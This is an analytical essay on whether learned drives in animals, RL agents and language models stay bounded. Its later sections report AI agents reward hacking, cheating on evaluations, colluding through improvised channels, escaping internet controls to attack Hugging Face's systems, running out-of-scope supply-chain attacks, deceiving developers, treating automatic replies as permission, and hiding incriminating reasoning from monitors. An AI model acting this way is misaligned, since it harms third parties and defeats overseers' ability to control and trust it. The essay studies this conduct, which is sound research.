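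In an experiment by Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), rats could get food for only one hour a day, and during that hour they could press a lever for stimulation instead. Some neglected food to the point of starvation. Hunger competed with the drive for stimulation, and a neglected need should become more urgent. In the squared-distance example, a unit of food is worth 9 when the animal is five units short and 19 when it is ten short. In the rats that starved, hunger evidently did not grow strong enough to outweigh the stimulation.

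However, the outcome depends on the circumstances. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* reports stimulating the same pathway in rats continuously for up to six weeks. The rats lost weight at first, but their weight stabilised within one to three weeks and then rose steadily while the stimulation continued. The paper concludes that this refutes the old idea that such stimulation outweighs the need to eat. But these rats received the stimulation whatever they did, so they didn't have to give any up to eat. Both results fit the narrower conclusion that stimulation doesn't abolish hunger, but that an animal may go hungry if it has to give up stimulation to eat.

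### Artificial agents with several needs

Designers can write a target level into an artificial agent's reward, and the choice of reward clearly affects the agent's behaviour. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) reports that Yoshida and colleagues found that simply rewarding an agent for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behaviour.

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) gave their agents four needs at once. The agent moves around a grid with a different resource concentrated near each corner. It sees only the nearby squares and its four internal levels. Each level starts at 0.5, has a target of 5 and falls by 0.004 at every step. The resources never run out, but an agent that stays with one of them gradually runs short of the other three. The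 agent learns over a single life of 30,000 steps.

They compared two designs of about the same size, both based on deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the long-run reward for each possible move. One used a single network, trained on Keramati and Gutkin's reward for all four needs combined. The other used four networks, each rewarded for only one need, and the agent usually made the move with the highest total across their estimates.

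The single network reliably brought its levels close to their targets, including when the experimenters chose different targets. It overshot at first, while the separate networks settled sooner. The single network also needed a long initial period of random moves to perform well. The separate networks did at least as well with almost no random moves, perhaps because the network for water learns about new places whenever the network for food moves the agent there.

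Halfway through some runs, the researchers fixed one of the four levels at 20, far above anything the agent had experienced. The separate networks kept the other three levels near their targets, but the single network's control of them deteriorated and did not clearly recover.

The combined reward is one possible explanation. With Dulberg and colleagues' exponents (*n* = 4, *m* = 2), a level stuck 15 units above its target contributes so much to D that changes in the other levels barely affect the reward. Moving another level from 0 to 1 then gives a reward of 0.8 instead of 9, and moving it from 4 to 5 gives 0.002 instead of 1. The 
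same feature that lets thirst dampen hunger in an animal can therefore leave the agent with little reward for meeting its other needs when there is one it cannot meet. The unfamiliar input may also have disrupted the single network, although the separate networks received it too.

The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a later version of this work, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), as a set of sub-agents that each learn one need and compete to choose the action. The 2023 paper suggests that the advantages of this design may explain why people have long described themselves as having several selves. Both designs stopped near 5 because their rewards peaked at 5, so dividing the agent did not create its limits. Deep Q-learning itself doesn't supply satiation either, since the same algorithm also plays arcade games, where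 it pursues a higher score without any target.

As with a capped reward, an agent can learn to stop at a target only if it reaches that target during training. Dulberg and colleagues' single network did, because it overshot its targets before settling. An agent must also observe its own level, or something correlated with it, because otherwise it can't tell a useful unit from an excessive one.

### Language models on balancing tasks

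Language models may also pick up human limits from the text they learn from, as the persona selection model suggests. The essay on alignment and human intuitions similarly argues that agents built by reinforcement learning would lack the reward people get from others' approval unless programmers wrote it in, while language models already show some of the behaviour this reward produces because they imitate people.

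Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can keep quantities in balance over a long series of decisions. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, and gave each task ten runs of 100 steps. At every step the model read the current state and its latest reward as text, then replied with the amounts it wanted to consume or harvest. There were four tasks:

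- keeping one internal level near a target despite random disturbances
- doing the same for two independent levels
- dividing up to ten units per step between two goods, each with diminishing returns
- harvesting potatoes that grow back faster when more of them remain

Both models mostly succeeded when they had one level to manage. They also waited when a random disturbance had pushed it too high, which was necessary because the agent can lower a level only by consuming nothing. With two levels, both models sometimes let one climb far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini did well for about 40 steps, then kept consuming the second resource until its level was more than 200 above a target of 100. In another run, the level ended almost 11,000 above the target.

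Models failed in a similar way when dividing ten units between two goods. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped collecting the second good after ten steps and finished with 1,076 units of the first and 154 of the second. If the rewards had been logarithmic, another unit of the second good would have been worth seven times as much as one of the first. An explicit hint that balance is rewarded improved performance, but in one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini still ended with 125 units of one good and 1,105 of the other.

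In the potato task, Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much for the best long-term yield. GPT-4o mini let the stock reach its maximum of 20 and then took too little, repeating the sequence two, three, four despite instructions to consume steadily.

The paper gives no failure rates, so it is unclear how often the models began maximising one quantity. It describes the failures as systematic and prints excerpts from three runs in which GPT-4o mini lost control of one of the two levels. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an online post about the same experiments, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add that some runs stayed successful to the end, but that models usually didn't recover once they had gone wrong. Most of the work took place during a nine-day hackathon in early 2025, so it is better evidence that these failures occur than of how common they are.

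### A drive or a lost thread?

The failures look like the behaviour of a system with an open-ended drive. Pihlakas and Kuriakose list this as one hypothesis, suggesting that models default to maximisation when they are uncertain. Another is that developers train models on weighted sums of separate rewards, which can make it optimal to pursue one quantity and ignore the rest. They also suggest that long, repetitive tasks push a model's internal activity into unusual states, or that the model starts to copy the pattern of its own recent answers. They claim only to have described the behaviour and have not identified its mechanism.

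The runs printed in the paper fit a model copying the pattern of its earlier choices better than they fit a drive to consume more. In the run that ended almost 11,000 above the target, GPT-4o mini chose 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 units in successive steps and, with a few interruptions, kept adding five until it reached 325, which looks like counting. In the run that ended more than 200 above the target, its last ten choices for the excessive level were 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 3. A drive to consume as much as possible would not explain this countdown, and neither would an attempt to return to the target, since that would have meant consuming nothing.

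Counting may also explain the lopsided harvests. Claude 3.5 Haiku allocated 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 units to the first good in consecutive steps, paused at 9, then stayed at 10, the maximum. GPT-4o mini started from an even split and moved to the opposite extreme in five equal steps. A system that valued both goods linearly, but one more than the other, should have gone to the extreme at once. The cycle of two, three, four potatoes doesn't maximise anything, but it is similarly repetitive.

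A later abstract of *BioBlue* also favours the copying hypothesis, but leaves open why the runaway behaviour appears only with several objectives. If copying were the whole explanation, a model controlling only one level should sometimes start counting too.

The failures probably weren't caused by full context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), because they began long before the windows filled up. Pihlakas and colleagues cite a similar result from Vending-Bench, a test by Backlund and Petersson in which language models run a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had some runs that failed, and the failures had no clear connection to when the context window filled up. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in irrelevant loops, which suggests that losing track of a long task is a general weakness and needn't involve a drive towards any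 quantity.

The BioBlue models didn't need the history of earlier steps, since each new message contained the information required for the next decision. Pihlakas and Kuriakose included it mainly to expose weaknesses in how models use context. To separate the explanations, an experimenter could take a state from a run that had gone wrong and give it to the model without the history. If the model still chose more of a resource that was 200 above its target, that would be evidence of a drive, whereas if it chose zero, the earlier pattern was probably responsible.

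This distinction affects the remedy. BioBlue's rewards fell when a level went too high, but the models only saw these rewards as text and were not trained on them. The experiment therefore shows that describing a ceiling to a model may not be enough to make it stop there, but it did not test what training on such rewards would do. Pihlakas and Kuriakose propose training language models on rewards with target levels or diminishing returns. The results from Dulberg and colleagues' agents give some reason to expect this to help. If the failures come from copying, however, the training would also need to include long runs in which the model has already begun to drift and gets a higher reward for correcting itself.

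## Do drives that language models learn from reward stay within the situations that trained them?

The models in *BioBlue* only read about their rewards and were not trained on them. When developers do train a language model on rewards, it already has concepts of cheating, honesty and permission from the text it learned from earlier. A maze agent that learns to run to the corner has learned little else, whereas a language model that learns to cheat on a coding test may have learned a trick for that test, a habit of cheating on tests in general, or a different idea of what sort of assistant it is. These possibilities would look the same in training but lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

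### How one bad habit spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues documented emergent misalignment, in which a model learns one narrow kind of misconduct and then misbehaves in unrelated areas. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, an OpenAI study, that learning something as narrow as writing insecure code can lead models to give harmful advice, deceive people or sabotage safety research.

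MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave models factual knowledge about reward hacks, then trained them by reinforcement learning in environments where such hacks worked. The models reliably learned to exploit the reward, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety work. Jagadeesh and colleagues take this timing as evidence that the training changed the models' behaviour broadly instead of adding one narrow skill. The experiment tested what happens once a model starts to hack. It did not measure how often models would discover hacks by themselves, because the experimenters had told them about the hacks.

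The OpenAI researchers also fine-tuned a model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice and directly measured how far the bad habit spread. The model's score on HealthBench, a test that grades medical answers by criteria that physicians wrote, fell by 0.35 on a normalised scale. Its scores on tests outside medicine fell by similar amounts: 0.36 on a test of general misalignment, 0.46 on a set of questions about alignment and 0.27 on a test of compliance with the rules that OpenAI publishes for its models.

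One explanation is that training changes which character the model plays, as in Anthropic's persona selection model. Wang and colleagues (2025) found patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to toxic characters, and strengthening those patterns increased misconduct on a wide range of tasks. Dupré la Tour (2025) found that fine-tuning on bad advice suppresses features related to explaining and advising, and that reactivating these features can restore good behaviour. If this explanation is right, a drive's trigger can be as abstract as the character the model is playing, and reward can strengthen the drive in situations that have nothing else in common with those of training.

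The characters can't explain everything, though. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many alignment tests. The average rank correlation between two tests was only 0.107, which is weak but above chance. The largest common factor explained 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15 to 21% in shuffled data. Good conduct on one test therefore predicts good conduct on another only weakly, and most of the variation is specific to particular tests or groups of tests.

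### Permission to cheat

The prompt used in training can change how far a habit spreads. In inoculation prompting, which Wichers and colleagues introduced in 2025, developers instruct a model to misbehave during training, which makes it less likely to misbehave later without the instruction. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a similar instruction, given while a model was learning to hack its reward, reduced emergent misalignment.

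The simple model of training saturation suggests one way this could work. Suppose a single total determines the probability of cheating, as θ did in the earlier example. If the total starts at −4.6, the model cheats 1% of the time. Without inoculation, training has to raise the total to 4.6 before the model cheats 99% of the time. All of that increase goes into a general tendency to cheat, which also applies in every other situation.

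Now suppose the prompt permits cheating, and the model's existing obedience to that permission adds 6.9 to the total. The total starts at 2.3, so the model already cheats 91% of the time and training needs to add only 2.3 more. If the general tendency and the response to permission share this increase equally, the general tendency rises by 1.15, to −3.45. Without the permission, the model then cheats about 3% of the time instead of 99%. These invented numbers show why the method would depend on a model that follows the instruction from the start. If the model ignored the permission, training would have to add as much as before, and the general tendency would rise more.

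In the complementary persona account, a model that cheats against instructions is acting as a cheat, but one that cheats because the prompt asked it to is being obedient. The act and the reward are the same in both cases, so the difference in what the model learns must come from the context in which it was rewarded.

Context therefore does limit a learned drive, and developers can partly choose that limit. But inoculation leaves the model just as willing to cheat when it has permission, perhaps more so. The protection depends on the model correctly judging whether it has permission.

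### Good habits spread too

Jagadeesh and colleagues asked whether reward could spread good conduct in the same way. They wrote descriptions of fifteen traits, such as honesty, openness to correction and avoiding unnecessary risk, and had a language model generate realistic conversations that tested these traits in twelve domains. One conversation might call for correcting an unsupported medical claim, and another for introducing a risky software update in stages. They then trained one model with reinforcement learning on data that was 5% these conversations and 95% OpenAI's standard mixture. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the standard mixture alone.

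The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests that other researchers had built independently, by an average of 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

For another model, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. That model did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On coding tasks that can't be solved honestly, it scored 0.400 for avoiding reward hacks, and the comparison model scored 0.136. That is a large gain from a little health training, although a model that never hacked would presumably have scored close to 1.

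Rewarding the good traits produced significant gains on seven of ten representative tests. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, they found no significant improvement on any of the ten, so the gains came from the reward rather than the topics of the conversations.

Some of the gain might come from caution. The model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and its refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused. The model might also have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. It did better on 14 of 16 tests built from real users' conversations, but by an average of only 3.6 points. The smaller gain is consistent with the model recognising tests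 to some extent, though the two groups of tests also differ in other ways.

Training on good traits also made the model somewhat more resistant to prompts for bad behavior. A prompt to play a bad medical adviser lowered the comparison model's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's score fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt to play a careful adviser improved both models by nearly the same amount, so the trained model still responded to prompts.

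It also held up better when the researchers fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. Its medical scores fell almost as far as those of the model described above, but its score on the test of general misalignment fell by 0.08 instead of 0.36, so the bad habit stayed much closer to the situations it was trained in. The comparison model had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so the extra stability might come from long training of any kind. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this and call the evidence preliminary.

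### Cheating on long tasks

Publicly released models also exploit faults in their tests. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a method the task disallowed. Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

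The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts with detected cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative, so METR must have detected cheating in every attempt it had at those tasks. The figures don't show whether Sol could have done the work without cheating.

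These results also don't show what Sol's goals were. METR believes the prompts in its testing software and the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced a different rate. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, though METR says their review did not change its conclusions or tone.

### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

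A month later, the same model took part in a much more serious incident while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so its size alone doesn't explain what it did.

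Early accounts described the agents as looking for answers to the test, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that they may not have considered the work cheating. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI going through the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

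Each agent had to obtain a secret string, called a flag, by exploiting one specified flaw in a program. The instructions said that an agent would fail if it used any other method. For perhaps 30 to 40% of the programs, the specified flaw could not produce the flag. Agents with these impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another through a shared software store. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

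Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without attacking the programs. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted these flags. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and wrongly believed that the scorer would check their records and disqualify any flag obtained improperly. They spent most of the next few days trying to defeat this supposed check.

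The maze agents went on collecting keys when they had enough, but the agents at OpenAI kept working while they thought their flags were worthless. A satiable drive would also have kept them working in that case, so the incident isn't evidence that the drive was open-ended. It does show that satiation depends on what a system believes it has. Keramati and Gutkin's animals overeat for a similar reason, because taste misleads them about how full they are.

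The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other runs, 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping their peers. Many had several motives, but for about 60% the main one was understanding or reaching the scorer. The investigators had little time to check these labels, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack.

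### Limits that did not hold

The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. The investigators found no agent that decided attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. Yet over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

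Ethical objections had some effect. One agent refused to take part because it saw the activity as malicious. Another decided not to interfere with machines running at Hugging Face, though it kept using credentials it had no right to. When an agent proposed emailing a real person to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human to what was happening, but none did.

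In the earlier notation, the agents' respect for limits mostly behaved like a good with a small, constant weight. It was present in their reasoning but did not become more urgent as the violations became more serious. The veto is only one episode, but it suggests that this respect carried more weight when an action resembled a familiar kind of wrongdoing, such as deceiving a stranger by email.

A second motive, the wish to help peers, made matters worse. It helped turn separate attempts at cheating into a joint project instead of competing with the drive to beat the scorer. Agents gave away discoveries that were of no use for their own tasks, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances in order to get information for the others. One agent ended its run with much of its budget left because it thought its own prospects were already close to nothing.

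Having several drives therefore restrains a system only if those drives conflict in the situation at hand. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the cooperation to training that rewarded models for working together through an official tool. It believes that the models generalised from this training and came to use improvised channels even when the tool was switched off, a setting where nobody wanted them to cooperate.

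### How the habits grew in training

The behaviour had appeared earlier outside cybersecurity. In May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet from linked documents that it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent kept looking for a way round the problem and tried to break into one of its few tools to get onto the internet. A few days later, an agent that needed a protein database file left a note asking other agents to upload it.

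OpenAI describes two agents that received a positive reward for similar behaviour, which made such behaviour more likely in future. One had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but its interface had no way to set the time, so it gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time. The other had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original and copied it.

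OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that cheating had become more common during the training runs that led to the incident. In one run, the models also probed their surroundings increasingly often for things they were not supposed to use. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant in that period, but more serious forms of it, such as sharing data, increased sharply.

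The behavioural selection model would predict this pattern, since training strengthened whatever had led to reward. The evidence is still a correlation, because OpenAI has not reported training a similar model without the faulty rewards. That comparison would show how much of the behaviour came from them. More capable models might also find more opportunities to cheat even if their inclination to do so stayed the same.

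The drive depended on context. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If each task counts once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that an OpenAI model had solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board. An agent with an achievable task and a modest budget rarely needed to look elsewhere, so watching it would have given little warning of what it might do when stuck.

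The instructions mattered even more. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside the scope of ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate of such attacks could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software that OpenAI uses in its products and their system prompt, which encourages the model to stay within bounds.

This is the strongest evidence from the incident that a learned drive can have a narrow reach, though it comes from the developer's own early tests. It also shows how much the restraint can depend on words someone has to remember to supply. Even a low rate can be too high when there are many agents. If an unprompted model attacked outside infrastructure in 10% of runs, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about 20 cases in every 20,000 runs. Those few cases could matter, since in July a single agent set up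 the message board that 1,200 agents came to use.

### Out of scope in simulation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, saw similar behaviour in its own tests. In one evaluation, agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks they could attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI had given the agents live internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It identified 19 events in which agents went beyond what it had authorised. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another laboratory's models. AISI could not be certain when an agent understood that its actions were real.

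AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a later test in which OpenAI's models were given a cyber evaluation, again with the filters off. Language models simulated the entire environment, so no action could affect a real system. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by corrupting software that the target relies on. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on targets outside the test in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

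AISI then changed the instructions to explicitly limit the exercise to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models ever did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

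Asking permission helps only if the model waits for a real answer. Astra's behaviour also illustrates a weakness of any restraint that depends on permission, including the restraint that remains after inoculation prompting. A model with a drive to go ahead has an incentive to treat an ambiguous answer as a yes.

OpenAI's own tests rank the two models the other way round. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket, gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. It also reports that monitors flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

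Both results can be true if the tendency depends on context. Astra may go out of bounds less often in ordinary office and coding work and more often in a difficult cyber test. A drive that appears only in a few unusual tasks would barely change an average over 54,000 mostly routine ones. The simulations may also understate or overstate the tendency. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave well to appear safe, or badly because it treats the consequences as unreal. AISI considers awareness of being tested the main limitation of its results, and OpenAI lists it among the limitations of its own.

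Lack of ability is also ceasing to limit what models do. In December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described a simulated company network whose designers had not deliberately left a way in. Both Astra models solved it with their safeguards disabled. The test measured skill on an authorised target, so it doesn't show how often either model would attack a target without permission.

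### Scoring well, obeying literally or overlooking the rules

These cases have at least three possible explanations. The models may have acquired a drive to score well, they may follow the given task too literally, or they may fail to recognize that a limit applies. Each would require a different remedy. Clearer instructions would help a model that overlooks limits, but they would do much less for one that recognizes a limit and crosses it anyway.

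Many agents in the Hugging Face incident wrote that the attack was out of scope, and one called what it had found a real security breach, so overlooked limits are a poor explanation for the incident. Astra's requests for permission also suggest that it recognised a boundary. It is more plausible that agents overlooked limits in AISI's earlier tests on the live internet, where they may have mistaken real systems for part of the exercise.

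Over-literal obedience fits some of the training examples well. The agent that took over a machine to change the time on a post did exactly what the instruction said. But following the instruction literally also earned the reward, so a drive to score well would have produced the same behaviour. ExploitGym is a better test of the two explanations because its instructions ruled out every route except one. An agent that followed them literally would have kept trying that route or reported that it was impossible. Instead, the agents tried to make a forbidden route look like the permitted one.

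That effort is the best evidence for a drive to score well. When the agents showed interest in altering their records, it was almost always to deceive the automatic scorer, and they rarely thought about hiding anything from people. But a drive to maximise one's own score doesn't explain why some agents gave up their own runs for others. They may have had a broader aim of getting any agent's task past the scorer, or a separate habit of cooperation. Some had also concluded that they had no chance of passing, so they had little to lose by giving up their runs.

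Researchers could separate these motives by giving agents the same impossible task and changing one condition at a time. They could tell one group that nobody would score the result. If cheating stopped, the agents were probably after the score, but if it continued, they more likely wanted to complete the task for its own sake. Another group could get full marks for correctly reporting that the task was impossible. A drive to score well would then favour honesty, and developers might be able to satisfy such a drive with few resources, as Redwood Research has proposed.

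The existing evidence also comes from an unrepresentative sample. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and the investigators received transcripts of about 1,300, which OpenAI chose for signs of the intrusion or of contact with the message board. This selection left out most transcripts of agents that got stuck and gave up. Incidents also become public because something has gone wrong. Help Net Security lists several other such incidents from the same months, such as Claude models gaining access to three organisations' systems after a configuration error left a test connected to the internet.

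Switching off a filter that blocks attacks doesn't change what the model is inclined to do, so it gives a clearer view of the drive, although it exaggerates the danger to the public. A system prompt, however, is part of the situation the model responds to, so researchers who leave it out may be measuring a drive that would hardly influence the model in ordinary use.

Better test results will not necessarily mean that these drives are weaker. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misconduct was so open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR warned that if later models misbehaved less visibly, they might only have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. If the monitors rely partly on that reasoning, some of the fall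 from 73 flags to 34 could be due to misconduct they missed.

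## Do competing drives survive as systems become more capable?

Competing drives can restrain a learned proxy drive only while they still influence what the system does. The maze agents and the models that attacked Hugging Face had several motives at once, and nothing forced those motives to be consistent. A more capable system might notice conflicts among its motives and resolve them. Researchers disagree about whether it would, and about what would remain of each drive if it did.

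### Paying to go round in circles

The classic argument that such conflicts get settled is the money pump. Suppose a tenant has two drives, one for saving money and one for space, and context determines which one she acts on. She takes the cheaper of two flats if their rents differ by more than 100 a month, and the larger one if they differ by less. She can choose among three flats.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Size |
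|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 50 m² |
| B | 1,080 | 60 m² |
| C | 1,160 | 70 m² |

She prefers B to A and C to B, because each step brings more space for only 80 more. But she prefers A to C, because A saves her 160. If she lives in A and the landlord charges 5 for each move, she will pay to move to B, then to C, then back to A. She is then back where she started, 15 poorer, with the same reasons to repeat the moves.

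A tenant who ranked the flats in one consistent order would refuse at least one of these moves. On this argument, a capable system, or the training that shapes it, will tend to remove such cycles. There are related arguments for the other conditions of expected-utility theory. Together they support the popular claim that an agent must either act like an expected-utility maximiser or be open to exploitation.

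The tenant keeps losing money only if someone finds the cycle in her preferences and keeps offering her trades, and she could escape by refusing to pay for a flat she has already paid to leave. Training would remove only the cycles that reduce the system's reward, so cycles that nobody exploits during training may remain.

### How drives might merge

Coordinating an agent's drives can also satisfy each of them better. Turner imagines an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds, and whose love of dogs makes it daydream when it should be working. If it has eight hours a day and wastes two switching between these interests, it has three left for each. A fixed schedule would give each of them four. Turner expects that an agent with enough time and enough ability to change itself would adopt some such arrangement, because it would better satisfy all its drives.

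He therefore grants that many minds made of shards would settle into expected-utility maximisers, but he calls this "a somewhat mild statement". He thinks the agent constructs a utility function to evaluate its own decisions. That function can value both dogs and diamonds, and the agent's drives would lead it to reject a function if it could foresee results that conflicted with them. In the example, neither drive gives the agent a reason to accept a schedule that cuts that drive's current three hours.

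This is only partly reassuring. An AI with crude drives might settle on a function that reconciles them without foreseeing where it leads, and competition with other AIs might rush it into doing so. Even a function that satisfies all of the AI's drives protects people only if some of those drives favour people. Turner adds that an agent would put little effort into planning for situations it doesn't expect to meet. Its motives might therefore become consistent mainly in familiar settings, but many of the failures in earlier experiments appeared in unfamiliar ones.

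The bargain also requires each drive to be able to secure its share. Shard theory itself gives a reason to doubt this, because it predicts that the more agentic shards, those that plan towards a goal in many contexts, will gain control. A drive for health can lead someone to choose a route home that avoids the sweet shop, much as Udell's drinker avoided bars. The craving for sweets is a simpler reaction that can't plan to regain influence, and it isn't reinforced while dormant. A lack of reinforcement alone need not erase it, since in Brown and Young's model the weight on diamonds stayed the same after diamonds disappeared from training. But training methods that penalise unnecessary parameters might gradually remove it.

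In *Value systematization* (2023), Richard Ngo suggests that agents may go further than striking a bargain between their values and come to treat earlier ones as special cases of simpler, broader values. For example, someone who cares about her family, her friends and strangers in distress might decide that she fundamentally values everyone's welfare, and then act on that principle even against her friends' interests. Ngo thinks shard theorists have been so keen to rebut the picture of a rational maximiser that they neglect how one might develop from simple habits.

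Systematisation, in which a broad principle absorbs narrower values, can remove a drive's independent influence. For example, someone who valued loyalty to friends for its own sake may come to value it only as far as it increases welfare. A learned proxy drive could lose its independent influence in the same way if the system came to treat it as a crude version of the intended goal. The proxy drive could also become the broad principle that absorbs the others.

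### Consistency without a single goal

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the theorems behind the popular claim don't establish it. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that we can describe an agent as maximising expected utility if its preferences between gambles meet certain conditions. The theorem doesn't imply that an agent that breaks a condition will lose anything. Showing that requires a separate argument for each condition.

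Thornley focuses on completeness, the condition that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. An agent with competing drives can easily violate it. For example, a traveller might be unable to rank a holiday in Rome against one in Oslo. If she were indifferent, adding a €50 voucher to the Rome trip would make her choose Rome. If her preferences are incomplete, she may still prefer neither.

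Someone could exploit her by getting her to swap Rome with the voucher for Oslo, and then Oslo for Rome without the voucher. She can avoid this loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down, so once she has given up Rome with the voucher, she refuses plain Rome. She never has to decide how Rome compares with Oslo, and nobody can lead her into an outcome that she ranks below one she could have kept.

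But after the first swap, she acts as if she preferred Oslo to plain Rome. Over many decisions, such commitments might add up to a nearly complete ranking that depends on the order of the offers. Thornley's argument shows that an agent can avoid exploitation without merging its drives. An agent might still merge them for other reasons, such as saving hours, as Turner's agent would.

In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (2022), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist questions why skill at reaching subgoals should require a "wrapper-mind", a mind organised around a single unchanging goal. People become very good at reaching subgoals, such as passing an exam or building a bridge, without one permanent aim above them all, and they revise what they want as they learn.

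A common response is that difficult work requires persistence. A system that does months of research must find subproblems, set itself new goals and try again when an approach fails. Developers deliberately train systems to do this. Such a system might be just as persistent in resolving conflicts among its own motives. But persistence within a task doesn't imply that all of a system's tasks serve one goal. The agents in the Hugging Face incident worked for days on defeating a scorer, yet some gave up their own runs to help others.

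How a system resolves conflicts between its drives may also depend on whom it interacts with. People rarely work out their values alone, and the values they settle on reflect what their friends and communities will accept. An AI would interact with developers who are trying to influence its values and, increasingly, with other AIs.

### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

These arguments make different predictions about what happens as models grow. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a language model's choices fit a single scale. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They then fitted a model in which the value of each outcome varies around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing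 *x* over *y* is

P = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability.

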